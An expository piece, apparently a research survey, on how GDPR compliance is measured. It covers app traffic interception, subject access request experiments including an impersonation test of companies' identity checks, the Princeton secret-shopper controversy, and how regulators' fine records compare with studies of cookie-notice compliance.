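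The rates of under 2% and 66% don't show that compliance fell, because the two studies sampled different kinds of apps and counted different recipients. The earlier study covered any app with an English notice, including many that sent nothing to advertisers, and counted only the 45 domains on its list. Morel's group counted all outside recipients, and its apps had adopted a standard designed for advertising. Those apps are only about 13% of the popular apps the group downloaded, so the 66% is not a rate for Android apps in general. *Investigating Data Flows from Android Games* (2026) cites a study in which 47% of 200 Android apps contacted trackers without the user's consent.

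A better way to isolate the effect of a choice is to run the same app with and without it. In *From Ad Identifiers to Global Privacy Control*, Zimmeck, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested 1,811 popular apps from the American store with Android's advertising opt-out on and off, and with and without a signal that Californian law requires many companies to respect. Neither the opt-out nor the signal substantially affected the apps' tracking.

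### Comparing traffic with the privacy policy

The same recordings can test whether a company describes its conduct truthfully. If the bookshop's app sends the phone's location to an advertising firm and the privacy policy never mentions location, the shop has probably broken its duty to inform. It proves little if the policy mentions location data that the recording lacks, because the app may collect them only when a customer looks for the nearest branch.

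App stores also display short privacy labels, which are easier to compare than policies. But developers fill in the labels themselves, and Apple and Google do not usually verify them, according to *How Decisions by Apple and Google obstruct App Privacy* (Kollnig and Shadbolt, 2023). A study that relies on the labels alone therefore measures what developers claim.

Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits*, compared the privacy policies of 2,611 Android apps from the Spanish store with the apps' labels and traffic. A language model read each policy and listed the kinds of data the company said it collected. The researchers found systematic discrepancies, especially in public-sector apps. Many involved technical data about the device, which the apps sent through outside libraries and cloud services.

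Public-sector apps mostly had policies in Spanish, while popular commercial apps mostly had them in English. An audit limited to English would have left out many of the apps with the largest gaps. The model's F1 scores were between 0.91 and 0.94 across the EU's 24 official languages, but it was tested on machine translations of policies that experts had already labelled. It may do worse on policies that lawyers originally wrote in Spanish.

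### What developers did when researchers wrote to them

Nguyen's group wrote to 11,914 developers, whose 17,795 apps were still in the store, and gave each a link to a report on what their apps had sent and to whom. Only 448 (3.8%) replied. Of the 139 who explained why they had not asked for consent, 66 said they relied on an outside library or app-building service to make the app compliant, and 40 believed it already was. Some thought having a privacy policy was enough. The library makers, however, held developers responsible. Facebook's code treated users as having consented by default, and its documentation left it to developers to ask.

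The team later rechecked the 2,791 apps whose developers had opened a report. By April 2021, 250 of them (9%) had stopped sending data to advertisers without consent, and another 99 were no longer available in the German store.

*Data Protection Can Sometimes Be a Nuisance* (Drescher, Moser and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a better letter would help. A scan of 138 apps from German cities found that 70 contacted a service based outside the EU, such as Google Analytics or Facebook, before the user had done anything. None of the 70 sent an advertising ID or other device identifier. The violation rate is 51% if the phone's IP address counts as personal data, and zero by the test Nguyen's group used. In July 2023, after the scan, the EU again permitted transfers of personal data to the United States under a new agreement.

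In March 2023 the team sent each of the 70 vendors one of three emails. The first only reported the finding, the second added instructions for fixing the fault, and the third explained the law. The team then rescanned the apps every week for six months.

| Email | Vendors | Replied | Fixed or withdrew the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding only | 23 | 6 | 0 |
| With technical instructions | 23 | 7 | 4 |
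| With legal explanation | 24 | 13 | 4 |

The advantage of the detailed letters is statistically significant, but it is based on eight apps, three of which the cities withdrew from the store. Neither study had a group that received no letter, so some of the fixes might have happened anyway. However, 23 vendors changed nothing after getting the plain email, which suggests that few would have fixed their apps without being contacted.

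Eight vendors said they had fixed the fault or would fix it, but the rescans confirmed only one of those fixes. Seven other vendors fixed the fault without having made such a promise. The researchers suspect that some of the promised changes were made but were insufficient, or that customer support and developers misunderstood each other. A company's statement that it had fixed a fault was therefore poor evidence that it had done so.

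Only five vendors completed the follow-up survey, so their reasons are only examples. Some distrusted an email from strangers, and one had taken it for advertising. One asked, "Perhaps we could be left alone?" Others rejected the legal argument or said that they would lose useful functions if they complied fully. Push notifications and crash reports often come in the same library as tracking, so it is hard to keep them without it.

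### Where interception stops working

Most errors in these studies make apps look more compliant than they are. A recording of the first half-minute misses data that an app sends only after the user logs in or buys something. An app may also scramble an identifier in a way the search does not recognise. Morel's group did not search for scrambled identifiers, although they found none when they checked some of the messages by hand. An app may also detect that the phone has been modified and not run, as happened with some of the 13,889 apps that Nguyen's group could not analyse.

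Interception also produces false alarms. The proxy records everything the phone sends, including the operating system's own messages to Google, and a study can wrongly attribute these messages to the app. Drescher and colleagues counted only services that an app contacted in every one of several runs.

Apple and Google make it harder to inspect apps. Kollnig and Shadbolt report that Apple encrypts every iPhone app, even free ones, so researchers may have to break copy protection, and risk breaking the law, to read the code. Google offers no official way to download apps in bulk for research and slows down those who try. Changes to Android have also made it harder to intercept traffic. Kollnig's team used a phone with Android 7, already outdated at the time, because their method for disabling certificate checks was unstable on newer versions. *mopri* (2026), which presents a new tool for analysing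 apps, warns that rapid changes in phone systems often make such tools obsolete. The EU's Digital Services Act may help, since it requires very large platforms to give approved researchers data for studying "systemic risks". Kollnig and Shadbolt argue that much research on app privacy should qualify.

Interception works because the regulated conduct, sending data, happens on a phone that the investigator controls. She knows which data are on it and can repeat the test without the company's permission. Once the data reach the company's server, she can no longer follow them and, as with websites, cannot see whether the company passes them on to advertisers. Frontier AI developers train and test their models on computers they own or rent, so outsiders have no equivalent of the phone for much of what the safety rules cover.

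She has to ask a company to learn what it holds on its servers, and she can then check its answer against her recording.

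## Requesting personal data and checking the answer

A researcher becomes a company's customer and then makes a subject access request, the usual name for a request under Article 15 of the GDPR.

### Inventing a customer

Herrmann and Lindemann (2016) describe the procedure in detail in *Obtaining personal data and asking for erasure*. They carried it out in 2014, under the directive that the GDPR later replaced. They installed 150 apps popular in Germany, used each for a few minutes and entered as many personal details as the app would accept. For each app they invented a customer with a random German name and birth date, and an email address at a domain they had registered. They used a university department in Hamburg as the postal address and told the campus post office to accept letters for the invented customers. A proxy recorded what the apps sent.

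A week later the "customer" emailed each vendor and asked informally for all the personal data it stored about her and the reason for collecting them. If another week passed without a satisfactory answer, she wrote again, citing the German data protection act and threatening to notify the regulator.

A researcher can score a reply on whether it is timely, complete and true. It is timely if it arrives within the legal deadline, including any valid extension. It is complete if it contains everything the company holds, though in practice she can only check for data she knows the company received. It is true if its statements match her recording, so a company fails if it denies collecting location data but its app sent the phone's coordinates.

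Herrmann and Lindemann accepted a reply only if it contained the actual values they had seen the app send, or correctly stated that there were none. By this test, 22% of vendors answered satisfactorily after the first email and 43% after the second. Some of the others only described the kinds of data they usually store, or pointed to their privacy policy, without looking up the customer's record. Part of the rise may not be due to the threat, because some answers to the first email arrived after the one-week cut-off.

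### Four years of requests to app vendors

The largest experiment of this kind is reported in *How do app vendors respond to subject access requests?* (2020). Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann sent requests to the same vendors, covering 225 apps, in 2015, 2018 and 2019, before and after the GDPR took effect. They posed as an ordinary German user and used each app for about ten minutes, according to Help Net Security's *The state of GDPR compliance in the mobile app space*.

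Vendors fulfilled between 15% and 53% of the requests, depending on the round. A request counted as fulfilled if the vendor sent the data or credibly explained that it no longer stored them. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Computer Scientists on Undercover Mission* reports a rate of 53% in 2018 and 41% in 2019, so the 15% must be from 2015.

The researchers could not tell how much of the initial rise was due to the GDPR, which became enforceable in May 2018, and how much to changes in their own emails. The 2015 request was informal, while the two later ones cited the law and warned that the researchers would notify the regulator if they received no reply.

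The fall between 2018 and 2019 is harder to explain away, because both emails carried the warning. The drop of 12 percentage points is also unlikely to be due to chance, with about 200 vendors in each round. The test accounts' age may have contributed. Over the whole study, 27% of the accounts vanished and 9% of the apps were discontinued, mostly without proper notice of what would happen to the data. A vendor that can no longer find an account has no data to send, so its score depends on how well it explains why.

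In each round, 19 to 26% of the vendors were unreachable or did not reply. To check whether the silent vendors were reading their mail, the researchers wrote to them under another false name and offered to promote their apps on a blog or YouTube channel. Of the vendors that had ignored the first round, 31% answered, many within hours, as did 22% of those that had ignored the third. These vendors had evidently chosen not to answer the access request or had lost it after it arrived.

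Between 7 and 13% of replies, depending on the round, contained deceptive or misleading statements. Others had broken download links or an incomprehensible structure, and one vendor sent sensitive data about a different person.

### Companies that know a visitor only by a cookie

An advertising company may hold a long record of someone's browsing without knowing their name. Urban, Tatang and colleagues (2019), in *A Study on Subject Data Access in Online Advertising after the GDPR*, therefore used software to browse the web and build a profile, and kept the software running so the cookies stayed active. They chose companies whose trackers appeared most often on popular sites, or that were most active in exchanging visitors' identifiers. In June and September 2018 they wrote to 38 of them, quoting the codes from each company's cookies. They asked what data the company stored, where it came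 from, whether the company used it for profiling and who else received it.

Twenty-one companies (55%) disclosed information in time, but only 13 (34%) sent a copy of the data in time. The paper also states that 58% missed the GDPR's deadline, which would mean that 16 companies met it rather than 21. The difference may be because the team used two deadlines, 30 days and 30 working days.

Some companies asked for a copy of an identity card, although a card cannot show whose browser a cookie came from. Some tracking companies claim that their data are anonymous and so not covered by the law. The researchers reject this because a profile attached to a cookie code still singles out one person.

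### When a tidy answer leaves things out

Suppose a researcher opens an account with the Ghent bookshop under an invented name and uses its app for 15 minutes. From her notes and recording, she knows of twelve pieces of data that the app sent: her name, email address, postal address, phone number, date of birth, one order, one book review, her newsletter setting, two searches for books about divorce, the phone's location and its advertising ID.

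She sends a request and receives a PDF six days later. It explains why the shop uses her data, names the recipients, gives storage periods and correctly lists the first eight of the twelve items in her notes. A study would record the shop as compliant if it only counted replies or copies, or only checked for the headings in Article 15. She can find the four missing items only by comparing the copy with her notes.

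The gap is a potential violation, and she should write again to ask about the four missing items by name. The shop may have deleted the searches after a few days. The advertising firm's library may have sent the location directly to the firm, in which case the shop never had it. If the shop now produces the searches, the first copy was incomplete.

Eight out of twelve probably makes the shop's answer look more complete than it is. Most of the twelve are things she typed in herself, which a shop can easily find in its customer database. She cannot list what the shop has worked out or bought, such as a guess that she has children, so she would not notice if it were missing. Even twelve out of twelve would not prove that the copy is complete. Any authority that questions a company has the same difficulty, including the EU's AI Office when it requests information from AI developers.

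If an organisation denies holding someone's data, a requester who doesn't already know of any data it holds usually can't check the denial. In *Collectively exercising the right of access*, Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten (2018) analysed 106 requests that they and five volunteers sent to organisations, mostly in the Netherlands, before the GDPR applied. About 80% eventually received an answer. Only about a third produced the person's data, and about a quarter led to a possibly untrue statement that the organisation held none. The researchers suggest comparing the replies that several people get from similar organisations. If one railway customer receives her travel history and another does not, the second has grounds to ask why.

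Two later teams compared the replies with data they had seen apps collect. In *RADS-Checker*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested 200 leading apps from a European app market. In *Lessons in VCR Repair*, Samarin, Kothari and colleagues (2023) tested 109 apps under California's privacy law, which gives residents a similar right to request their data from larger companies. The share of apps that pass falls with each further check.

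| What the researchers count | European app market (200 apps) | California (109 apps) |
|---|---|---|
| Any reply | No overall figure | 80 (73%) |
| Personal data supplied | 34 (17%) | 69 (63%) |
| Everything the researchers had seen the app collect | 1 (0.5%) | 9 (8%) |

The European figures probably understate compliance, for two reasons. First, all 34 copies came from apps whose privacy policies promised a copy. Where a policy promised only "access", the team asked to see the data instead, so the 17% may well understate how many companies would send a copy on request. Second, the completeness test is strict. The team logged each time an app read one of ten kinds of data from the phone, such as its location or network type, but a company can't disclose data it never received. An app may, for example, check for Wi-Fi before downloading a video without sending the result to the company.

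Most of the copies were still inadequate. Half of them lacked more than 80% of the kinds of data the app had read, and only 6 of the 14 apps that read the phone's location reported it correctly.

How customers had to ask also made a large difference. Among the apps that promised a copy, 23 of the 30 that took requests through account settings delivered one, compared with 8 of the 15 that used a web form and 18 of the 72 that used email. Kröger and colleagues had likewise concluded that requests would go badly as long as vendors took them by email and processed them by hand.

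Samarin's group could check the answers more reliably, because they recorded the data leaving the phone. They used each app for 15 to 20 minutes on a modified version of Android that let them read even traffic protected by certificate pinning. In their replies, about 50 companies left out the advertising ID that their apps had sent, and 12 left out precise location. Eight companies replied that they held no data on the customer, but apps from seven of them had sent the advertising ID, and one of those seven had also sent precise coordinates.

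These omissions may not be deliberate. When an outside library in an app sent data directly to another company, the researchers counted that data as collected by the developer, because California law covers indirect collection. A developer that accurately reports everything in its own database can therefore still give an incomplete answer. To answer fully, it would have to know what the libraries in its app do, and many developers seem not to, judging by the letters that Nguyen's group sent them.

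Rates from these experiments are also easy to misreport. In a table of earlier work, Samarin and colleagues give 19 to 26% as the share of vendors that answered Kröger's team, but that is the share that did not answer.

### Large online services

Big platforms mostly let users download their data from a settings page, so researchers avoid the problem of unanswered emails but still have to check what the download contains. Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, used software to plant known data. Between October and December 2024, the software watched short videos on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, liked some at random and logged everything it did. It ran nearly thirty sessions on each platform, with 20 to 25 videos per session.

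TikTok's download listed every video watched and every like. YouTube's contained 99.5% of the logged entries. Instagram's was complete for the home feed. For the Reels section, it listed the likes but none of the videos watched. Instagram had clearly recorded activity there, but the likes alone don't prove that it still held a list of the videos watched.

TikTok's perfect score covers only views and likes on a single test account, not the interests that TikTok infers about a user or the data it gets from advertisers. All three platforms failed another part of the test because their downloads did not properly explain why the company collected the data, who received them and how long it would keep them. The researchers accept that some of this information may appear on the platforms' policy pages, but argue that Article 15 requires the company to give it to the person who asks.

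The missing storage periods make it harder to judge whether a copy is complete. Instagram supplied at most two weeks of viewing history. That copy is complete only if Instagram deletes the history after two weeks, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it does. TikTok supplied about six months of history to some users and about fifteen months to others, even within Germany and within France.

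*Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (Pöhn and Gruschka, 2025) used real accounts instead. Two long-time customers requested their data from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and WhatsApp. None of the seven companies met every requirement. Microsoft did worst. Its request process was hard to find, some of its authentication codes never arrived, and the one export that arrived lacked even the account's registration data.

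A real account holds years of history that a short test cannot create, but its owner has no full list of what the copy should contain. The researchers therefore said that they could not prove that any copy was complete. However, they could compare copies from November 2018 with copies from November 2023. Amazon's newer export contained 44 additional files with data from 2018 or earlier, some of it from 2012. Apple's also contained old data that had been missing the first time. Both companies' 2018 copies must therefore have been incomplete. Repeating a request after some years takes little effort and can reveal such gaps, but it misses anything that a company leaves out both times.

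Invented customers also have a weakness, because companies' systems may treat them differently from real ones. Pöhn, Mörsdorf and Hommel (2023), in *Needle in the Haystack*, used both kinds at 27 services. Google's export for the real user contained browsing history and emails. The invented user had also used Google's browser, but the researchers found no trace of that browsing in the export. Otto, a German retailer, deactivated the invented customer's account after a month, before the researchers had asked for the data, but kept sending advertisements.

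### Copies sent to the wrong person

A company should give personal data only to the person the data describe. *GDPArrrrr* (Pavur and Knerr, 2019) tested whether organisations follow this rule. Pavur posed as Knerr, with her consent. He opened an email account in her name and wrote to about 150 organisations, knowing only her full name, some email addresses and phone numbers. His letter was designed to make people hurry. It demanded data from every kind of file, hinted at a security breach and offered proof of identity only through a "secure, online portal", which many organisations do not have.

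Slightly more than half of the organisations held data about Knerr. Of these, about a quarter, or roughly twenty, sent sensitive information without checking who was asking. Another 15% asked for proof that would be easy to steal or forge, such as a signed statement. About 40% asked for something the impostor could not supply, most often an email from the address on the account or a login. Some relaxed their requirements when pressed. A gaming company sent the data after Pavur said he had forgotten the password, and a British rail operator agreed to accept a postmarked envelope instead of a copy of a passport.

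Pavur used information from the first 75 organisations to make his letters to the next 75 more convincing. By the end he had Knerr's US Social Security number, ten digits of her credit card number and old passwords that still worked on at least ten accounts, including one for online banking. The percentages are rough because the organisations were a convenience sample and he knew Knerr.

A high response rate does not prove compliance, because a vendor that sends data to anyone who asks would answer every request while endangering its customers. Around three-quarters of the vendors that Kröger's team contacted did not check the identity of the person asking. A study that counted only copies received would have treated any data these vendors sent as evidence of compliance.

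Judging companies only by whether they withhold data from an impostor would be just as misleading, because a company that ignores every request would pass. Herrmann and Lindemann posed as a customer and wrote to 120 websites from an unrelated email address, asking for that customer's data. About 20% would have disclosed data, 30% explicitly refused, and 43% never replied, some probably because they hadn't read the request. A fair test needs both a genuine request and a false one, preferably for different accounts. Herrmann and Lindemann used the same account for both and later worried that the first email had influenced the answer to the second.

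Identity checks also complicate the scoring of honest requests. Eight of the 109 companies in Samarin's study sent nothing because they could not verify the invented customer's identity to their satisfaction. Some may have been properly careful, but at least one company wanted a notarised affidavit, which California's rules forbid, and such a demand can deter people.

### What undercover requests cost

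Each of these requests takes up the time of employees who have not agreed to take part in research. Herrmann and Lindemann acknowledged this, but saw no other way to find out how companies treat ordinary customers. They also threatened complaints that they never made. Mahieu and colleagues largely avoided deception, because their volunteers were real people asking for their own data, but the requests were still a burden. Organisations told them that earlier campaigns of requests had felt almost like a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a server with traffic. The researchers recommended that larger studies spread their requests more evenly.

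A study at Princeton University and Radboud University in the Netherlands ran into much greater trouble in 2021. According to the project's Princeton page, the researchers used software to take websites from lists of popular sites and tracking companies, search for the right email address and send an email asking how the site handled requests under the GDPR and the California law. The email described the study if the software rated the address as fairly likely to be correct, and came from an invented user if the rating was very high.

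MediaPost's *Princeton To Delete Data From Botched 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study* reported that those emails did not mention Princeton or research and asked for an answer within 45 days. Some recipients feared a lawsuit or an investigation. Smaller sites are exempt from the California law, but many of their operators do not know this and may have paid lawyers to find out, according to Boing Boing's *Princeton study tricked small websites into thinking they could be sued* (2021). MediaPost's *Princeton Apologizes For Controversial 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study* quoted a blogger who wrote, "I verged on a panic attack for nothing". Jeff Kosseff, a professor of cybersecurity law at the US Naval Academy, said the university should reimburse some operators for their legal costs.

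The researchers chose this design because companies may behave differently when they know that someone is studying them, which is why academics often use "secret shoppers". The emails did not ask for personal data, and the team had promised not to name any site. Princeton's ethics board had decided that the project was not research on human subjects, because it concerned the practices of websites. A critic replied in *FLOSS developers and open web activists are people too* that nobody had asked the people who run those websites whether they wanted to take part.

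The critics had the stronger argument here. In the app experiments, the "customer" had at least used the service, and the company could answer by looking up a record. The Princeton researchers emailed legal questions to strangers, some of whom ran a site alone and had no duty under the law in question, and automating the emails repeated this mistake across many sites.

Jonathan Mayer, who led the study, apologised, accepted responsibility and promised to write up the episode as a case study in research ethics. The team stopped sending emails on 15 December 2021, told recipients to disregard the earlier message, and deleted all the responses on 31 December, leaving no data from which to calculate a compliance rate. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warned in *Data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests* that the affair might have made it harder for real people to use their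 rights.

Samarin's group spent more than a year working out how to avoid such problems. They wrote only to companies whose privacy policies mentioned the California law, used the companies' own request channels, asked for data rather than legal explanations, and took care not to sound threatening. They argued that the public interest in knowing whether the law works outweighs the burden on companies, and that a resident's request is valid whatever the motive. The choice of recipients matters because these arguments are a good defence when a company has invited such requests, but would be weaker if the recipient were an exempt blogger.

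The precaution excluded 51 of the group's initial 160 apps because their policies did not mention the law. Some of those companies may be exempt, but others may be ignoring the law, so the 73% reply rate probably overstates how well companies in general respond.

Automated downloads avoid most of the burden, since a platform's software can prepare another copy with almost no extra work. But researchers who rely on them tend to study large companies rather than firms like the Ghent bookshop, where an employee has to search for the data by hand. Regulators have used questionnaires to examine the right of access, but a company that receives one knows a regulator is asking.

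## Regulators' records of complaints and fines, and whether enforcement changes conduct

Unlike researchers, data protection authorities can order a company to hand over documents and fine it for what they find. Their records of complaints, investigations and penalties are a poor measure of how many companies break the law. They are more useful for studying whether enforcement makes companies change, though researchers who have studied this disagree.

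### Who keeps the records

Nobody publishes a complete official list of GDPR fines, as Nouwens and colleagues point out, so researchers rely on partial collections. The law firm CMS runs the Enforcement Tracker, a database of published fines that gives the company, amount, date and type of violation. It held 2,685 fines on 1 March 2026, plus 377 with an incomplete date or amount, according to CMS's *Numbers and Figures* (2026).

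GDPRhub is a wiki run by noyb, a Vienna non-profit that files complaints against companies and campaigns for stricter enforcement. The wiki summarises authorities' decisions whether or not they led to a fine. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026), which uses GDPRhub, reports that it covers more than 2,000 national cases.

The EDPB publishes the authorities' own counts in its annual report. It also keeps a public register of final decisions in cross-border cases. By January 2025, more than 270 of these decisions concerned the right of access, according to the EDPB's *2024 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2025).

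The table gives the newest totals. The figures for 2025 come from GRC Report's *GDPR Enforcement Tops €1.1 Billion in 2025*, which cites the EDPB's annual report. Digital Watch's *GDPR violation reports surge across Europe in 2025, study finds* gives the total from the law firm DLA Piper.

| Record | What it counts | Newest total |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement Tracker (CMS) | Published fines with a known date and amount | 2,685 fines, about €6.11 billion, from 2018 to 1 March 2026 |
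| DLA Piper's survey (Digital Watch) | Publicly reported fines | €7.1 billion since 2018 |
| EDPB's annual report (GRC Report) | Fines that authorities report to the EDPB | 2,161 fines, over €1.145 billion, in 2025 |
| GDPRhub (Dimova and colleagues) | Summaries of decisions, with or without a fine | More than 2,000 cases |

CMS's tracker gained 440 fines in the year to March 2026, about a fifth of the number that authorities reported for 2025. The periods differ by only two months, which cannot explain the gap. Most of the missing fines are probably small ones that nobody published. Slovakia alone issued 542 fines in 2025, averaging €865, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*. That is more than the tracker added for the whole of Europe. The Slovak figure conflicts with GRC Report, which names Germany as the country with the most fines,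 at 499. CMS's *Enforcement Tracker Report 2026 Executive Summary* (2026) says that the true number of cases is likely to be significantly higher than the tracker shows.

Small fines add little to the total value. In 2025, Ireland issued only four fines, but they came to nearly €531 million, almost all of it from a single fine on TikTok. France issued 84, worth €486 million. Together, the two countries accounted for nearly 90% of the total.

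The two law firms' totals since 2018 differ by about €1 billion, and appeals are a likely reason. DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026* (2026) warns that companies have successfully appealed against fines in most countries, that some authorities keep fines confidential, and that its French figures may include fines under the ePrivacy rules. CMS's total rose by only €487.6 million in a year that included TikTok's €530 million fine, so CMS must have removed or reduced some older entries, probably including one from Luxembourg. noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) puts Luxembourg's fines at about €124 million a year from 2018 to 2023, or €746 million altogether, yet none of the ten largest fines in CMS's list comes from there. The removal of one very large Luxembourg fine would explain about three-quarters of the difference.

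### Why fines do not count violations

Between 2018 and 2023, 1.3% of the cases before EU authorities ended in a fine. This figure, which noyb calculated from the EDPB's statistics, covers both complaints and investigations that authorities opened themselves. The share ranged from 0.03% in the Netherlands to 6.84% in Slovakia. In Spain, which has published more fines than any other country, the authority received 15,128 complaints in 2022 and issued 378 fines, equal to 2.5% of the complaints.

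noyb regards these figures as proof of weak enforcement, and says that authorities often drag cases out for years. That may be true, but a complaint is not the same as a violation. Some complaints concern lawful conduct, and many may concern the same company. An authority can also settle a justified complaint by getting the company to send the missing data. And because cases take so long, some of the Spanish fines of 2022 probably arose from complaints made in earlier years.

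noyb also points out that Spain issued 3.7 million speeding tickets in 2022. The comparison is less damning than it looks, because a speed camera measures every passing car against a known limit. A data protection authority usually has to wait for someone to notice a problem and complain, and then has to investigate.

How many violations an authority finds depends on how hard it looks. Suppose two countries have 1,000 firms each. In country A, 600 break the law and the authority detects 2% of them, or 12 firms. In country B, 300 break the law and the authority detects 6% of them, or 18 firms. Country B's records would show more offenders than country A's, even though half as many of its firms break the law.

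$$\text{cases} = \text{violators} \times \text{detection rate}$$

$$\text{A: } 600 \times 0.02 = 12 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 300 \times 0.06 = 18$$

Country B has half as many violators as Country A but 50% more cases, so ranking the two countries by number of cases would put them in the wrong order. If A's authority hired more investigators and doubled its detection rate, its cases would rise to 24 without any firm behaving worse.

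Estimating the number of violators from the number of cases requires dividing by the detection rate, which is usually unknown. A rough comparison is possible for cookie notices. Dimova's team searched GDPRhub for summaries that mention cookies and found 287 cases in 23 countries. In the same countries, Nouwens's crawl found about 82,000 notices on popular sites without a reject option on the first screen. There were therefore fewer than four cases per thousand such notices, even though the cases had accumulated over several years and some had nothing to do with reject buttons.

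The few violators that authorities pursue are not a random sample either. According to CMS, the Spanish authority has fined one telecoms company more than 80 times, so even a complete count of fines would not show how many companies broke the rules. The campaign group noyb says that its litigation led to €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in fines that authorities imposed between 2018 and 2023. If that is right, nearly 40% of the total reflects noyb's choice of targets.

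The number of recorded fines also depends on national practice. Spain accounts for 1,048 of the 2,685 fines in the tracker, but this may only be because it publishes fines of a few hundred euros while other countries publish just the large ones. The Swedish authority prefers to start with advice, warnings and reprimands.

### What companies tell the authorities

Authorities can also ask companies directly. In 2024 the EDPB coordinated a questionnaire on how organisations handle subject access requests. Thirty authorities contacted 13,893 organisations, and 1,185 (8.5%) responded.

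Each authority then gave its impression of the organisations that had answered. One rated their compliance "very high", eleven "high" and seven "average". Ten others said the answers were too varied or too few for an overall rating. The EDPB summarises this as about two-thirds of authorities finding compliance between average and high. This share of authorities cannot be converted into a compliance rate for companies, because the authorities had no common definition of "high".

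The low response rate probably makes the picture too favourable. All the organisations under formal investigation answered, but many did not where the questionnaire was voluntary. The EDPB lists fear of an investigation among the possible reasons. Organisations with a good procedure were probably more willing to answer, since they had more to report and less reason to fear an investigation. Several authorities let organisations answer anonymously, and only some asked for internal documents to check the answers.

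The authorities were surprised that about 74% of the organisations reported receiving no more than ten access requests in 2023. These included some large organisations and some that people had already complained about to the authority. The EDPB suspects that many organisations do not recognise access requests or keep no central record of them. An organisation that overlooks requests may sincerely report that it handles them all well.

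The field experiments found much worse compliance. App vendors fulfilled only 41% of the requests in Kröger's 2019 round. Some of the difference may be real, since the two kinds of evidence cover different organisations and half of those that answered the questionnaire were public bodies. But a questionnaire mainly shows whether an organisation has a procedure, while an experiment shows what customers receive when they use it. The authorities' own comments fit the experiments better than their ratings do. Several noted that organisations search too few of their systems when compiling a copy, which would produce the kind of gaps the researchers found.

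noyb reports a worse figure still. It found that organisations had ignored or inadequately answered 83.5% of the access requests it reviewed, according to Digital Watch's *NOYB highlights access request failures*. If these requests came from people who had turned to noyb for help, the rate would be too high for requests in general, just as the authorities' ratings are probably too generous.

The questionnaires reveal what outsiders cannot observe, such as who handles a request inside an organisation and why it gets mishandled. The authorities have continued to use them. In 2025, 32 authorities asked about the right to have data erased, and 764 organisations answered (EDPB, 2026). The topic for 2026 is the duty to tell people how their data is used.

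### Do fines work?

In noyb's survey of people who handle data protection inside companies, 67.4% said that a fine against their own company would move its decision-makers towards compliance, and 61.5% said that fines against other organisations would have an influence. noyb concludes that more fines lead to more compliance, but the survey measured only what respondents expect.

They may also have a reason to give that answer, because the threat of a fine helps a data protection officer get a budget. noyb has an even clearer interest in the result, since it has filed around 800 cases, according to PPC Land's *GDPR pros want less paperwork, not fewer rights*. For a later survey in July 2025, noyb recruited the 510 data protection officers through its own social media accounts and newsletter. Its followers probably care more about enforcement than the average officer does.

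The national figures do not show a simple link between fines and compliance either. Slovakia had the largest share of cases ending in a fine and one of the highest rates of minimally compliant cookie notices in Nouwens's study (25%). But Bulgaria had the second-largest share of cases ending in a fine and the second-lowest compliance rate (4%), while France issued fines in only 0.10% of cases and had a compliance rate of 23%. Most of those fines had nothing to do with cookies, so a fairer test needs records of cookie enforcement. Two research teams have run such a test.

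Dimova and colleagues studied how cookie notices changed over time. They chose 11,364 sites with European national domain endings for which an archive held copies from 2018 to 2024, and replayed those copies at 25 points in that period. A browser opened each page while a proxy answered its requests with content from two web archives, so that the old cookie notice appeared. The team then ran an extended version of Bouhoula's crawler on the replayed pages.

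The software found a notice at every point in time on 2,479 of the sites. The number of these sites offering both an accept and a reject option rose from 73 (2.94%) in September 2018 to 760 (30.66%) in September 2024. Because the sites are the same throughout, a change in the mix of sites cannot explain the rise.

The level is less reliable than the trend. Dimova's team found a lower rate of reject options than Nouwens's 45% for about the same time, even though the team counted options on later screens and Nouwens covered only the first. The main reason is probably that the team used archived pages. Replaying these pages turned up only 53.2% of the notices that the team found by hand, and notices supplied by consent platforms often failed to load. In 2024, sites that used the two biggest platforms had a reject option about twice as often as sites with home-made notices, so missing the platforms'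 notices lowers the measured rate.

The team compared 23 countries to see whether enforcement was related to compliance. Countries with more cookie cases in GDPRhub tended to have more sites with a reject option (r = 0.42, where 0 is no correlation and 1 is a perfect one). The correlation was stronger for countries whose data protection authority had published guidance on cookie notices (r = 0.62).

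Nouwens's team had less encouraging results. In a regression, it found no effect of fines on compliance (p = 0.357), though compliance was 2.8 percentage points higher where the authority had issued guidance. The consent platform mattered much more, explaining 17.8% of the variation. The two teams set up their tests differently, as the table shows.

| | Dimova and colleagues | Nouwens and colleagues |
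|---|---|---|
| Unit compared | 23 countries | About 270,000 site addresses in 31 countries |
| Compliance | A reject option on any screen | A reject option on the first screen, plus the other conditions for minimal compliance |
| Enforcement | Number of cases that mention cookies | Whether the authority had ever imposed a fine |
| Result for enforcement | r = 0.42 | No detectable effect |
| Result for guidance | r = 0.62 | 2.8 percentage points more compliance |

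### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies define compliance differently, but this does not explain the disagreement. Denmark ranks first among the 23 countries in Dimova's study, with a reject option on 61% of sites in 2024, while only 17% of Danish notices met Nouwens's stricter definition. However, the correlation between Nouwens's strict national rates and Dimova's counts of cases is about 0.63, higher than the one Dimova's team found with its own rates. Without Spain, which has by far the most cases, it is still 0.51.

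More importantly, one team counted cases and the other looked at fines. An authority can order a site to change its notice without fining it. Dimova's table lists 15 cookie cases for Denmark, 19 for Austria and 25 for Germany, but no fines for any of the three countries, all of which have above-average compliance.

In the same table, an average of 31% of sites had a reject option in 2024 in the 14 countries with a recorded cookie fine, compared with 33% in the nine countries without one. Dimova's data therefore show no link between compliance and whether a country has a recorded fine, which matches the result of Nouwens's test. The studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Countries with many cases have better notices, and whether any of those cases ended in a fine seems to make no difference.

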